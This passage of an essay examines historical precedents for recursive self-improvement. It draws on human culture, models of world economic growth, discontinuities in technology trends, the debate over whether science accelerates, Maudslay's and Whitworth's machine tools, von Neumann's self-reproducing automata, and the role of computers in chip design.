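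Genewein and colleagues emphasise the difference in the genetic row, where AI systems have rapid and detailed access to their own "genetic" setup and people never did. They infer that changes in basic design could play a much larger part in improving AI than they have in human progress since *Homo sapiens* appeared. A useful mutation might take 20,000 years to reach everyone in a human population, whereas a better training method can go into the next model and be in every copy from the start.

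For thousands of years, human culture grew while the brain stayed nearly the same. History has no example of people using a large stock of knowledge to build a better brain and then giving that brain the same knowledge to work with. An AI system that did the equivalent would still have to wait for experiments to show which changes helped.

### Human culture's answers to the four questions

1. The output does improve the improver, and much more directly than in natural selection. People invented writing, schools and the scientific method, and these made later people better at inventing. Culture may also have improved the brain by making larger brains worth their cost, but only through natural selection, over a very long time.

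2. The fixed part is mainly the brain. No one who learned something useful about thinking could use it to grow more neurons, make them faster, or give a child a finished skill. Human genes have kept changing, and Yudkowsky cites evidence that they may have changed a hundred times faster since farming began. He expects that much of this concerned things like digesting milk and wheat, not intelligence. This fixed brain is the strongest reason to think that recursive self-improvement would differ in kind from human progress.

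3. One person can pass an idea to another in minutes, but it takes 20 or 30 years for a new generation to learn what the last one knew and start adding to it. Writing and printing made ideas spread much faster. They did not make children learn faster, and scientists now often study for longer before they contribute anything new, because there is more to learn.

4. Progress was extremely slow and then sped up. People and their ancestors made similar stone handaxes for more than a million years. Brain size grew by a steady percentage and then stopped, while technology went on to accelerate without it. A loop can therefore speed up even when its most important part stays fixed, provided that enough of the rest can improve.

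## Past accelerations of the world economy and of science

Human technological progress sped up while the brain stayed the same, and economists have tried to measure by how much. They usually use world product, the value of everything people produce in a year. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts it at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC and about $74 trillion in 2019, both at 1990 prices. Nearly everyone agrees that growth has been far faster in the last few centuries than ever before, but they disagree about whether it jumped from one steady rate to another or accelerated all along.

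### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) looked for jumps in a series of 54 estimates of world product going back two million years. Most of the estimates came from the economist Brad DeLong, who calculated early world product from population because nearly everyone lived close to subsistence until recently. Hanson found that three growth modes, long periods in which the economy grows at a roughly constant rate, fit the series with an average error of 1.7%.

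| Mode | Doubling time | Speedup over the mode before | Growth it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times | over 580-fold by 2000 |

The mode before hunting is the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. Hanson includes it only as a reference point, because brain growth is not economic growth.

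To measure how sudden each change was, he combined the old economy, x, and the new one, y, with the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). If a is large, the total follows the larger economy, so the growth rate changes abruptly when y overtakes x, whereas a value close to zero blends the two growth rates over a long period. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which helped farming and drew workers from it. The second change was so gradual that, on this model, industry did not overtake the older economy until 2020.

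Hanson's fitted curve was heading toward a doubling time of 6.3 years, a rate never observed in the world economy. When he wrote, the economy was doubling about every 15 years. Growth has since fallen short of his formula, which implies that world product should have grown by a factor of about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019. By Roodman's figures, it only doubled.

If another change of the same size followed industry, the new doubling time would be between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67 million-fold in a year. Even if the change took as many doublings as the industrial one, it would take little calendar time. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first affects growth noticeably in 2041, and within six years the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. His estimates of the date are much less precise. Some methods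 gave 1976 and 1996, which had already passed, and others gave dates from 2067 to 2120. In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he settled on a change "within a century or so" to an economy that doubles every month or faster.

The forecast that the next doubling time will be a matter of weeks depends on treating the industrial change as a single jump. Hanson also fitted a simpler model, a sum of four exponentials, which did almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%. It splits the industrial change into two smaller steps, with doubling times of 58 and then 15 years. Its forecasts for the next doubling time run from about 18 days to 4 years, so it allows a much milder next step. When Hanson fitted both models only to data up to 1900, the simpler one predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, closer to the actual 37-fold growth than the 22-fold predicted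 by the model he prefers.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derives smooth acceleration from two assumptions. The first is that inventing an idea takes the same effort however many people use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that better technology increases the population rather than income per person. More people then have more ideas, which support more people, so the population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. This corresponds to a returns exponent of 2 in the growth equation.

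The estimates roughly agree. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until AD 1, by 0.073% until 1600, and by about 2% in the 1960s. A curve of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population over the previous two thousand years and announced, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

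Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. The larger regions began with more people, so they should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then by Australia. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island, the smallest region, had died out. The chance of the five regions falling into this order at random is 1 in 120.

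This is good evidence that isolation and small populations hold technology back, but weaker evidence for Kremer's equation. A larger landmass also has more plants and animals that people can domesticate, so size could have helped for another reason. And when Kremer fitted the equation to the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, compared with 0.36 in his sources.

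Roodman extended this approach from population to the whole economy. In one of his examples, labour, capital, skills, technology and yearly output all start at 1. People reinvest the output, which raises each input to 2. Doubling the workers, factories and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvesting 4 raises each input to 6, and output to 36. Each input runs 1, 2, 6, 42, the same faster-than-exponential series that appears when improvement arrives in rounds. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have risen only in proportion to the other inputs.

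Roodman then added random shocks, such as plagues and lucky inventions, and fitted the model to world product since 10,000 BC. He estimated the returns exponent at about 1.55. In half of the simulations starting from 2019, world product reached infinity by 2047. He takes this as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could also collapse, not as a literal prediction. In a variant where growth uses up natural resources, the boom ends in a crash.

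The model fits the modern period poorly. When Roodman fitted it to the data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Growth was again unusually fast up to 1870 and 1913, so the 19th century looks more like a jump than part of a smooth curve. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model implies. Hanson's preferred model also predicted more growth in recent decades than occurred.

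### Why growth stopped accelerating

Kremer's model also offers an explanation for the recent slowdown. Once technology improves faster than the population can grow, incomes rise. When incomes are low, families have more surviving children as they get richer, but when incomes are high, they choose to have fewer. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. Davidson argues that this change in family size explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed.

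Kremer estimated how strongly new technology depends on the number of people and on existing technology. In the notation used earlier, his estimates are λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. If the population is fixed, the returns exponent is 1 − β, or 0.4, and growth slows. If the population grows by 1% a year for reasons unrelated to technology, technology eventually grows at a steady 2% a year. But if the number of researchers rises in proportion to technology, the exponent is 1 + λ − β, or 1.6, and growth accelerates.

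AI could restore the last of these. A company can't use extra money to increase the number of people born, and those people would take more than twenty years to become researchers anyway. But it can buy more chips and run more copies of an AI system. If those copies can do nearly all the work that people do, higher output again produces more workers, who produce more ideas. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* concludes that it is consistent to expect steady growth while population growth doesn't depend on output, and faster-than-exponential growth if output again turns into more workers.

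Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such forecasts are very sensitive to one parameter. When machines replace labour entirely, output depends only on things people can accumulate, raised to some power. If the power is slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually prevail, and if it is slightly above 1, output goes to infinity. That is correct, but diminishing returns can take a long time to prevail. With a power of 0.95 and no new technology, the growth rate from investment falls by only about 11% each time the stock of machines increases tenfold. A more serious obstacle would be a task that machines could not do or an input, such as land or energy, that nobody could increase quickly.

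### How much the ancient figures can bear

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, checked the sources of the early population estimates and found very little evidence for them. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He thinks a single change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

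An error in a single population estimate can turn an apparent acceleration into a slowdown. Kremer's table lists 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth rises from about 0.037% a year in the first period to 0.061% in the second. If the true figure for AD 1 were 50% higher, at 255 million, the rates would be about 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth would have slowed.

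In the discussion under the essay, Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were probably useless, but he still believed that growth had accelerated continuously. Growth kept speeding up after 1500, where the records are better, and a model with three separate growth rates should fit better even if it is false, because it has more numbers to adjust. Roodman, also commenting on the essay, was more willing to believe in jumps, though he thought they might all be in the past. But he pointed out that Hanson's jumps also lead to something like a singularity, because if the economy doubles in days during the next growth mode, the mode after that could arrive within days too.

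The poor data weaken the evidence for a regular pattern more than the evidence that growth can change speed. Three jumps of similar size would be some reason to expect a fourth, and a smooth curve over twelve thousand years would be some reason to expect that growth path to resume. Without reliable ancient figures, only the acceleration of the last few centuries is well documented. It still shows that world growth can speed up many times over without a machine designer or a change to the brain.

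### Jumps in single technologies

A sudden advance in AI need not begin with a jump in the whole economy, so the history of individual technologies is also relevant. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) examined 38 trends. It measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend a new result came. For example, if a record that had been rising by 2 units a year went from 600 to 800 in five years, that would be 100 years of progress in 5, or a jump of 95 years.

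*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that caused large, robust jumps in progress. A jump counted as large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and as robust if the researchers judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
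| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | about 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
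| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

At least one such jump occurred in 32% of the trends. This is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to have jumps. Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* used a different method and found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. AI Impacts found about one large, robust jump for every thousand years of a trend, so they are rare in any given year.

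Several of the ten jumps had ordinary causes. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before they could fly far enough to set a record for crossing the Atlantic, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best ships. An AI system could produce a similar jump if it improved steadily at research but remained useless on its own until it could finish a whole project. The *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was mostly a mistake and lost money for years.

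How early the *Great Eastern* seems depends on the trend an observer expects. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had followed something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The hyperbolic trend did not continue, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

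Grace also noticed that jumps often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump. The highest working temperature of superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition up to 2012, had a jump of ten years or more.

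### Is science already a self-improving system?

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, thinks science is the best precedent for self-improving AI and gives no reason to expect an explosion. Scientists use earlier discoveries to make new ones, and they do so more effectively with computers, journals and better instruments. Yet in a 2017 essay he called the progress "measurably linear". He argued that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. His earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, adds that this happened even though the number of scientists and engineers was growing exponentially.

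Chollet explains this by arguing that any improvement in one part of a system exposes a bottleneck in another. As knowledge grows, students take longer to learn enough to add to it, each researcher covers a narrower field, and larger groups find it harder to share what they know. He expects similar bottlenecks to slow self-improving AI.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet had written that self-improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress in practice, and Yudkowsky replied that a graph of world product refutes this on almost any timescale. The economy has bottlenecks too, but people find ways around them. Economic growth refutes the general claim but is weaker evidence against the claim about science, since an economy can also grow by adding workers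 and factories. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear, which he blamed on bureaucracy and on brains having to learn everything again in each generation.

Whether scientific progress is linear depends heavily on how it is measured. Medicine, one of Chollet's examples, shows this. An adult's annual risk of dying doubles with about every eight years of age, so halving the risk at every age adds roughly eight years of life. If medicine cuts the risk by a constant percentage each year, life expectancy rises linearly while the risk falls exponentially.

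Physics has the same problem. If we judge a discovery by how much it changed what physicists already knew, two half-centuries that each doubled that knowledge will seem equally productive, and exponential growth will look linear. In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, an AI Podcast interview, Chollet rejected the number of published papers as a measure because it mostly reflects how many people work in science. He is right, but his preferred measure, the density of significant results over time, requires someone to decide how significant each result is.

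In older counts, discoveries appear to grow exponentially rather than linearly. Hanson cites the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who found that the number of "important" discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. At those rates, a century brings 32 times as many discoveries but 1,024 times as many engineers, so discoveries per engineer fall by a factor of 32.

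This falling return is the part of Chollet's argument that still holds when progress is measured differently. New Savanna's *Investment and the conditions for exponential growth* (2020) quotes the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found research productivity falling "in virtually every place we look", including in computer chips. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, adds that research productivity was already falling when growth was at its fastest. Galileo could make discoveries with a small telescope, while today's astronomers need detectors several kilometres long. Science kept its pace because the number of scientists kept rising.

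Diminishing returns slow a loop, but its pace also depends on how fast research effort grows. In Price's figures, discoveries double once for every two doublings of engineers. If AI allowed research effort to double every year instead of every ten, and that relationship held, discoveries would double every two years. This could last only while the supply of artificial researchers kept growing that fast. For the loop to speed itself up, each doubling of effort would have to more than double the quality of the researchers' software. Forethought estimates that AI software probably meets this condition, because it has been improving faster than the number of people working on it has grown. But those people also had growing computing power for their experiments, so part of the improvement may be due to hardware.

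Science has grown by adding scientists whose brains stayed the same, so its history gives little indication of what better or faster minds would do. Yudkowsky mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online, so a large group of weaker players could not match a stronger one. He guesses that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed up AI progress fiftyfold, and that computers a thousand times faster would speed it up at most fivefold. Neither estimate is based on data, but both allow for the bottlenecks Chollet describes and still leave room for a very large acceleration.

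### The economy's and science's answers to the four questions

1. The output does improve the improver. Better farming fed more people, who had more ideas, and better instruments and journals helped scientists make further discoveries. Since family size stopped rising with income, the first of these links has been much weaker.

2. The fixed part is the individual researcher. Kremer's model needs no increase in anyone's ability to invent, only more people. Schools and computers have made researchers more productive, but nobody has been able to copy a trained scientist.

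3. One round still takes the twenty years or more needed to raise and train a researcher. Ideas and machines spread much faster than that, which is how world product came to double in less time than it takes to train a scientist.

4. World growth sped up enormously, though only the last few centuries have reliable measurements. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown at a steady percentage, which corresponds to a returns exponent of about 1, but only with ever more researchers. Progress in science looks linear or exponential depending on the measure, and on either view each researcher adds less than before.

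## Machine tools that make machine tools

Industrial growth depended on machine tools, which are power-driven machines that cut or shape metal. A lathe, for example, turns a piece of metal against a cutter. Engineers also used machine tools to make parts for other machine tools, and this is the oldest case of machines producing better machines. One might expect a lathe with a slightly crooked part to cut slightly crooked parts, making each generation of tools a little worse than the one before.

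### Three plates

Most machine tools need a flat surface for their parts to slide along. *The testing of plane surfaces* (1912) says the only way to make a flat plate without one to copy is to make three and work them against one another until they all fit.

Three plates are needed because two can fit together perfectly without being flat, if one is domed and the other hollow. With three plates, if A is domed, B and C must both be hollow to fit it, but then they don't fit each other. If a, b and c are the heights of the plates' centres above their edges, a pair fits when its two heights add up to zero. All three pairs fit only if a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and c + a = 0, which requires all three heights to be zero.

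Suppose plate A starts with a dome 8 thousandths of an inch high, plates B and C start flat, and working two plates together removes the mismatch equally from both.

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| A against B | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| B against C | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| C against A | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| After a second round | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| After a third round | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

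After the first step, A and B fit perfectly, but more work on that pair would never make either of them flat. Only a comparison with the third plate reveals that they aren't flat.

CircuitousRoot, a website on old workshop methods, warns that the usual explanation is too simple, partly because three plates with the same twist, like propeller blades, also fit one another. Turning one plate by 90 degrees reveals the twist.

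Engineers coat one plate with red pigment, press another against it, and scrape away the high spots that pick up pigment. They don't need a flat plate or an accurate machine to start with, because the accuracy comes from comparing the plates rather than copying one. They have to stop when the remaining errors are too small to show up in the pigment.

### Correcting a screw

The London engineer Henry Maudslay built a screw-cutting lathe in about 1800. According to the Science Museum Group's *Henry Maudslay's original screw-cutting lathe, c.1800*, a long lead screw moved the cutter along while gears kept it in step with the turning workpiece, so the cutter left a spiral thread. *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480* points out that such a lathe can only pass on the accuracy its builder gave it. If the lead screw is one part in a thousand too long, every copy will be too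 long by the same proportion.

Maudslay therefore had to find another source of accuracy. Holtzapffel, in *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws*, lists some of the methods Maudslay tried. He reversed the lead screw end for end, used different parts of it, and sometimes linked two lead screws so that the cutter moved by the average of the two. If one screw was 3 thousandths of an inch ahead at some point and the other was 1 thousandth behind, the cutter was only 1 thousandth ahead.

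He eventually made a brass screw about seven feet long, with a total error of less than a sixteenth of an inch, or about one part in 1,300. To correct such small errors, he attached the cutter to the short arm of a lever whose long arm was ten times as long. The long arm followed a bar set at a slight angle, and the short arm pulled the cutter back a tenth as far as the long arm moved. Correcting an error of one part in a thousand with gears would have required one wheel with 1,000 teeth and another with 999.

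To take out a sixteenth of an inch, Maudslay had to set the bar five-eighths of an inch out of line over its whole length. If he misplaced it by a hundredth of an inch, the error in the new screw was only a thousandth. So a fairly crude adjustment could produce a fine correction, and the corrected screw could drive the next lathe.

A straight bar spreads its correction evenly, so it can't fix a thread that is too coarse in one place and too fine in another. Maudslay and his friend Barton, who used a different method, each made a screw 15 inches long. The screws matched exactly when placed side by side, and both men considered them perfect. In 1810 the instrument maker Edward Troughton examined them with a pair of microscopes and found errors along their whole length. Maudslay and Barton then made better ones.

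Troughton's microscopes were the kind used to read the scales on astronomical instruments, and some of the finest of those instruments were accurate because of earlier lathes. According to doc.surf's *Screw cutting lathe*, the instrument maker Jesse Ramsden used his first screw-cutting lathe to make better lathes, then used those to build a machine for marking scales. Better tools had therefore helped people find faults in tools, as well as cut metal.

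### From Maudslay to Whitworth

Joseph Whitworth trained in Maudslay's workshop and opened his own in Manchester in the 1830s. The Linda Hall Library says that Maudslay could make surfaces accurate to a thousandth of an inch and that Whitworth's were a hundred times flatter, which implies errors of about a hundred-thousandth of an inch. Whitworth explained how to make such surfaces in a paper to the British Association in 1840.

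In the same decade he invented a machine that could measure a millionth of an inch. Professional Engineering's *The stunning sensitivity of the IMechE Archive's 'Millionth Machine'* describes an 1859 demonstration in which the machine detected the expansion of a one-inch iron bar after someone touched it with a finger. Iron lengthens by about 12 millionths of its length for each degree Celsius, so warming the bar by less than a tenth of a degree is enough to add a millionth of an inch. Body heat can therefore affect precision at this scale as much as the quality of the tool does.

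Professional Engineering adds that engineers had previously considered a sixteenth of an inch accurate. This may describe ordinary workshops, but it can't be true of the best ones, since Maudslay's surfaces were already about 60 times better. Ordinary workshops remained well behind. In 1871 Whitworth made them a simpler measuring machine, accurate to 1/40,000 of an inch, because the more sensitive one was unsuitable for everyday use, according to the Science Museum Group's *Whitworth's workshop length measuring machine*.

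Making machine tools also continued to rely on human skill. According to CircuitousRoot, people still scrape the finest sliding surfaces by hand, as they did in the early 19th century.

### From guns to cars

Greater accuracy also made new products possible. Carlsson (1983), in *The Development and Use of Machine Tools in Historical Perspective*, thinks James Watt's steam engine would probably have failed without John Wilkinson's new boring machine, which made the engine's cylinder round enough. Steam engines then helped ironmasters produce more iron, which engineers used to build more machines, and those machines created demand for more machine tools.

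The economist Nathan Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, studied how such improvements spread through American industry. Rifles and bicycles have little in common as products, but the factories that make them all have to drill, mill and grind metal. Rosenberg called this use of the same processes across industries "technological convergence". It meant that a toolmaker who solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution to several others. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, later applied the idea to computing.

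Gunmakers did much of the early work on milling machines, which cut metal with a rotating cutter, and on turret lathes, which hold several cutters on a revolving head. Sewing-machine makers needed similar equipment, and in 1878 a manufacturer built the first Columbia bicycles in a corner of a sewing-machine factory. Turret lathes developed for making bicycle hubs later proved useful for making locomotive parts. Inventors had struggled with the typewriter until they took it to Remington, a gunmaker with skilled machinists. After 1900, carmakers bought 25 to 30 percent of all machine tools.

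Toolmakers also improved their designs by borrowing from some products. Rosenberg cites a report that the machines for making Colt revolvers had their working parts arranged around a centre, like the revolver itself. He also quotes an engineer who said that toolmakers could borrow many successful mechanisms from cars.

Knowledge also spread through people. *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States* (Thomson, 2010) describes how the Brown and Sharpe company used its inventions to make sewing machines and machine tools, sold equipment to other firms, and trained workers who left to found inventive firms.

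However, Trebat argues in *Technological Advance and the "Military-Industrial Complex" in Early America* that the US War Department drove the basic innovations, and that the military supported decades of refinement before consumer markets were large enough to matter. If so, tools and products began to reinforce each other only after a government had paid for their early development.

According to Thomson, American firms used virtually no machine tools in 1820 and about 1,050,000 in 1930. Inventors received fewer than one patent a year for metalworking lathes between 1836 and 1846, and about 90 a year around 1920. But the number of machinery workers had grown from 13,000 to 773,000, and lathe patents per worker fell from one a year for every 3,400 workers in 1870–71 to one for every 8,400 in 1920–21. Patents are a rough measure of invention, partly because early inventors did not patent some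 important machines, but these figures suggest that invention kept growing because more people worked with machines, not because each became more inventive.

### Butler's mechanical kingdom

Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after moving to New Zealand. In June 1863 he sent a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. It describes machines as a new kingdom of life that had developed from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern* much faster than animals or plants ever had. In this kingdom, usefulness to people took the place of natural selection. Butler suggested, for example, that watches might one day drive clocks to extinction.

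Butler wrote that machinery was already helping to make machines, "often after its own kind", but that it relied on people to reproduce, feed and repair it. He thought machines might eventually reproduce without help, because people would have an interest in making this possible. He predicted that people would become to machines what dogs and horses are to people, and he called for the immediate destruction of every machine.

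Butler was right that machines can keep improving without goals of their own, as long as people want better ones. But his comparison with evolution leaves out most of what Maudslay did. Mutations are undirected, whereas Maudslay built his lever to remove an error he had already measured. People created the new designs as well as reproducing the machines.

### Von Neumann's threshold

In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could make something as complicated as itself. Living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and over long periods some have become more complex. This is puzzling because a machine that builds another must apparently contain a full description of it, as well as the equipment to follow that description, and so should always be more complicated than what it builds.

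Von Neumann's solution was a machine with three parts, surrounded by a supply of components. A constructor builds whatever a set of instructions describes. A copier duplicates the instructions without interpreting them. A controller runs the constructor and then the copier, puts the copied instructions into the new machine, and releases it. If the instructions describe these same three parts, the machine produces a complete copy of itself, including the instructions.

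If the instructions also describe another device, the machine builds that too. A random change to that description alters the device without stopping the machine from reproducing, so the machine's descendants inherit the change. According to *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann wanted machines that could not only copy themselves but also evolve to perform increasingly complex tasks.

Von Neumann concluded that automata below a minimum level of complexity can make only simpler automata, while those above it can make equally complex or more complex ones. He later guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts. A lathe is far below it, since it can cut a screw for another lathe but cannot build the whole machine. But a workshop with tools and skilled people can build another workshop.

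However, a more complex product needs longer instructions, and the constructor does not write them. It would follow instructions for a useless machine just as it would for a brilliant one. Crossing the threshold removes an objection to the idea that machines can build more complex machines, but it doesn't explain how they would get better designs. Random changes and selection could produce some, as they do in living things, but perhaps very slowly.

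### Making and designing

In von Neumann's terms, the machine-tool loop lacked a way to produce its own instructions. The tools improved how people carried out designs, but people still supplied the designs. Better tools affected design indirectly, by making ideas such as Watt's engine practical and by giving engineers more mechanisms to borrow. But a better lathe did not make Maudslay better at thinking of a correcting lever, and Whitworth learned from Maudslay in the same way as any other apprentice.

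Arguably, giving the design work to a machine would just remove the slowest part of this loop. Suppose each new tool takes ten months to design and two to make, and each generation of tools halves the time it takes to make the next. Successive rounds take 12 months, 11, 10.5 and so on, but never less than 10.

Now suppose a computer program takes over the design work and does it in one month. The rounds then take 3 months, 2, 1.5 and so on, approaching one month. Progress eventually becomes about ten times as fast as before, but the program is no better at designing in the last round than in the first. The loop has the same structure as before, even though a machine now does the designing.

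The pace changes if each round also improves the program. If design time halves along with making time, the rounds take 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on, until they reach some limit, such as the time it takes to cut the metal or test the result. A program that designs only lathes would not get this benefit. Chip design software comes closer, since it runs on the chips it helps to design.

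A machine that does the designing is therefore different in kind from earlier machine tools only if the process also makes it a better designer. Even then, better designs may not be enough to sustain progress. Maudslay and Barton also needed someone to find the errors they had missed, and a better designer would not necessarily be better at judging its own work.

### Machine tools' answers to the four questions

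1. The output does improve the improver, and more directly than in evolution or the wider economy. A corrected screw can go straight into the next lathe. But the improvement is in the accuracy and speed of making things, not in the ability to design them.

2. The fixed part is mainly the human designer, who could learn from earlier designs but could not use a better lathe to get a better brain.

3. The time needed to make parts fell greatly. Carlsson mentions a machine that reduced the time to make a flywheel from 18 minutes to about one. But about 40 years passed between Maudslay's lathe and Whitworth's paper on flat surfaces, because people still had to find errors and invent ways to remove them.

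4. Accuracy improved about a hundredfold from Maudslay to Whitworth. Carlsson then quotes a historian who found that most changes to the main types of tool between 1850 and 1914 were minor, though together they made the tools much more capable. Lathe patents grew by about 14% a year between the early 1840s and about 1860, from a very low starting point, and by about 4% a year over the next sixty years. The number of tools in use rose enormously, but there is no sign that their improvement kept accelerating.

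## Computers used to design computers

Engineers have used computers to help design new computers for decades. A lathe can cut a screw for the next lathe, but computers can also do part of the design work. This makes chip design the closest precedent for recursive self-improvement before modern AI.

### From a description to a chip

An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors, tiny electrical switches. A person checking one transistor a second without a break would need more than 300 years to check ten billion. So engineers write a description of what the chip should do, in a language that looks much like a programming language, and chip design software does most of the remaining design work.

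One program turns the description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Each gate is a small group of transistors that performs a simple operation. Other programs decide where each gate goes and find paths for the wires. More programs then check whether the layout still matches the description and whether its signals arrive on time.

Timing matters because a clock coordinates the chip, and signals have to get through a chain of gates before the next tick. If the slowest chain takes 0.25 billionths of a second, the chip can run at up to 4 billion ticks a second. If one long wire adds 0.05 billionths of a second to that chain, the limit falls to about 3.3 billion. Finding these slow chains takes realistic simulations of the chip's physics.

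Engineers cannot test a chip design on every possible input. A circuit with 128 bits of input has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need more than ten trillion years to test them all. Engineers instead simulate the cases that seem most likely to fail and prove some properties mathematically. Both take so much computing that no team could design a modern chip without the chips of the previous generation.

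### Naam's Intel

In 2010 Ramez Naam used this dependence to argue against a runaway intelligence explosion. In the passage Vinding quotes, Naam says that large groups of people working with software and shared stores of knowledge are already superhuman intelligences. He gives Intel as an example of such a group that improves itself. Faster chips let its engineers run more detailed simulations and hand more of their work to software, which helps them design faster chips.

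But Intel's percentage growth slowed as it got larger, and so did Google's growth in revenue, employees and servers. Naam concluded that positive feedback is powerful but that negative feedback tends to appear too and slow things down.

Intel is a good counterexample to the claim that any self-improving system must explode. The company's growth is a poor measure of the feedback loop between computers and chip design, because revenue depends on demand for chips and can slow while the chips keep improving on schedule. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled at a steady rate of about once every two years.

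In his opening post for the debate in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson described cycles in which one kind of tool helps to improve a second, which helps to improve the first. He thought that especially favourable bursts of mutual improvement "usually run out quickly". The burst in chips was unusual by that standard, since it lasted for about half a century.

### Eighteen times the effort

Much of the answer is that the industry kept adding researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment, then divided it by the average pay of highly educated workers to find how many researchers the money could have hired. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept doubling at the same pace. Each researcher therefore contributed an eighteenth as much percentage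 growth in 2014 as in 1971, a fall of 6.8% a year.

The fall is large by every measure, but its exact size depends on whose research spending is counted. The most conservative measure gives a factor of 8, and a broad one gives 26. Counting Intel alone gives 347, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

Bloom and colleagues also estimate β, the strength of diminishing returns. Research productivity in chips fell by about 7% a year while transistor counts grew by about 35%, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. Their estimate for the US economy as a whole is 3.4, so chips had unusually mild diminishing returns. Research productivity in chips fell so quickly because the amount of research was growing rapidly.

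With a fixed number of researchers, a β of 0.2 would imply a returns exponent of 0.8. Transistor counts would then have grown about a thousandfold between 1971 and 2014, instead of about three-million-fold, and the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to about eight.

Engineers got better computers every few years throughout this period. These figures already include any help the computers gave, since it would have raised what each researcher achieved. Better tools were therefore not enough to keep progress exponential, and the industry had to keep hiring. Engineers in 2014 had the same kind of brain as engineers in 1971 but faced harder problems, and their better computers made up for only part of the added difficulty.

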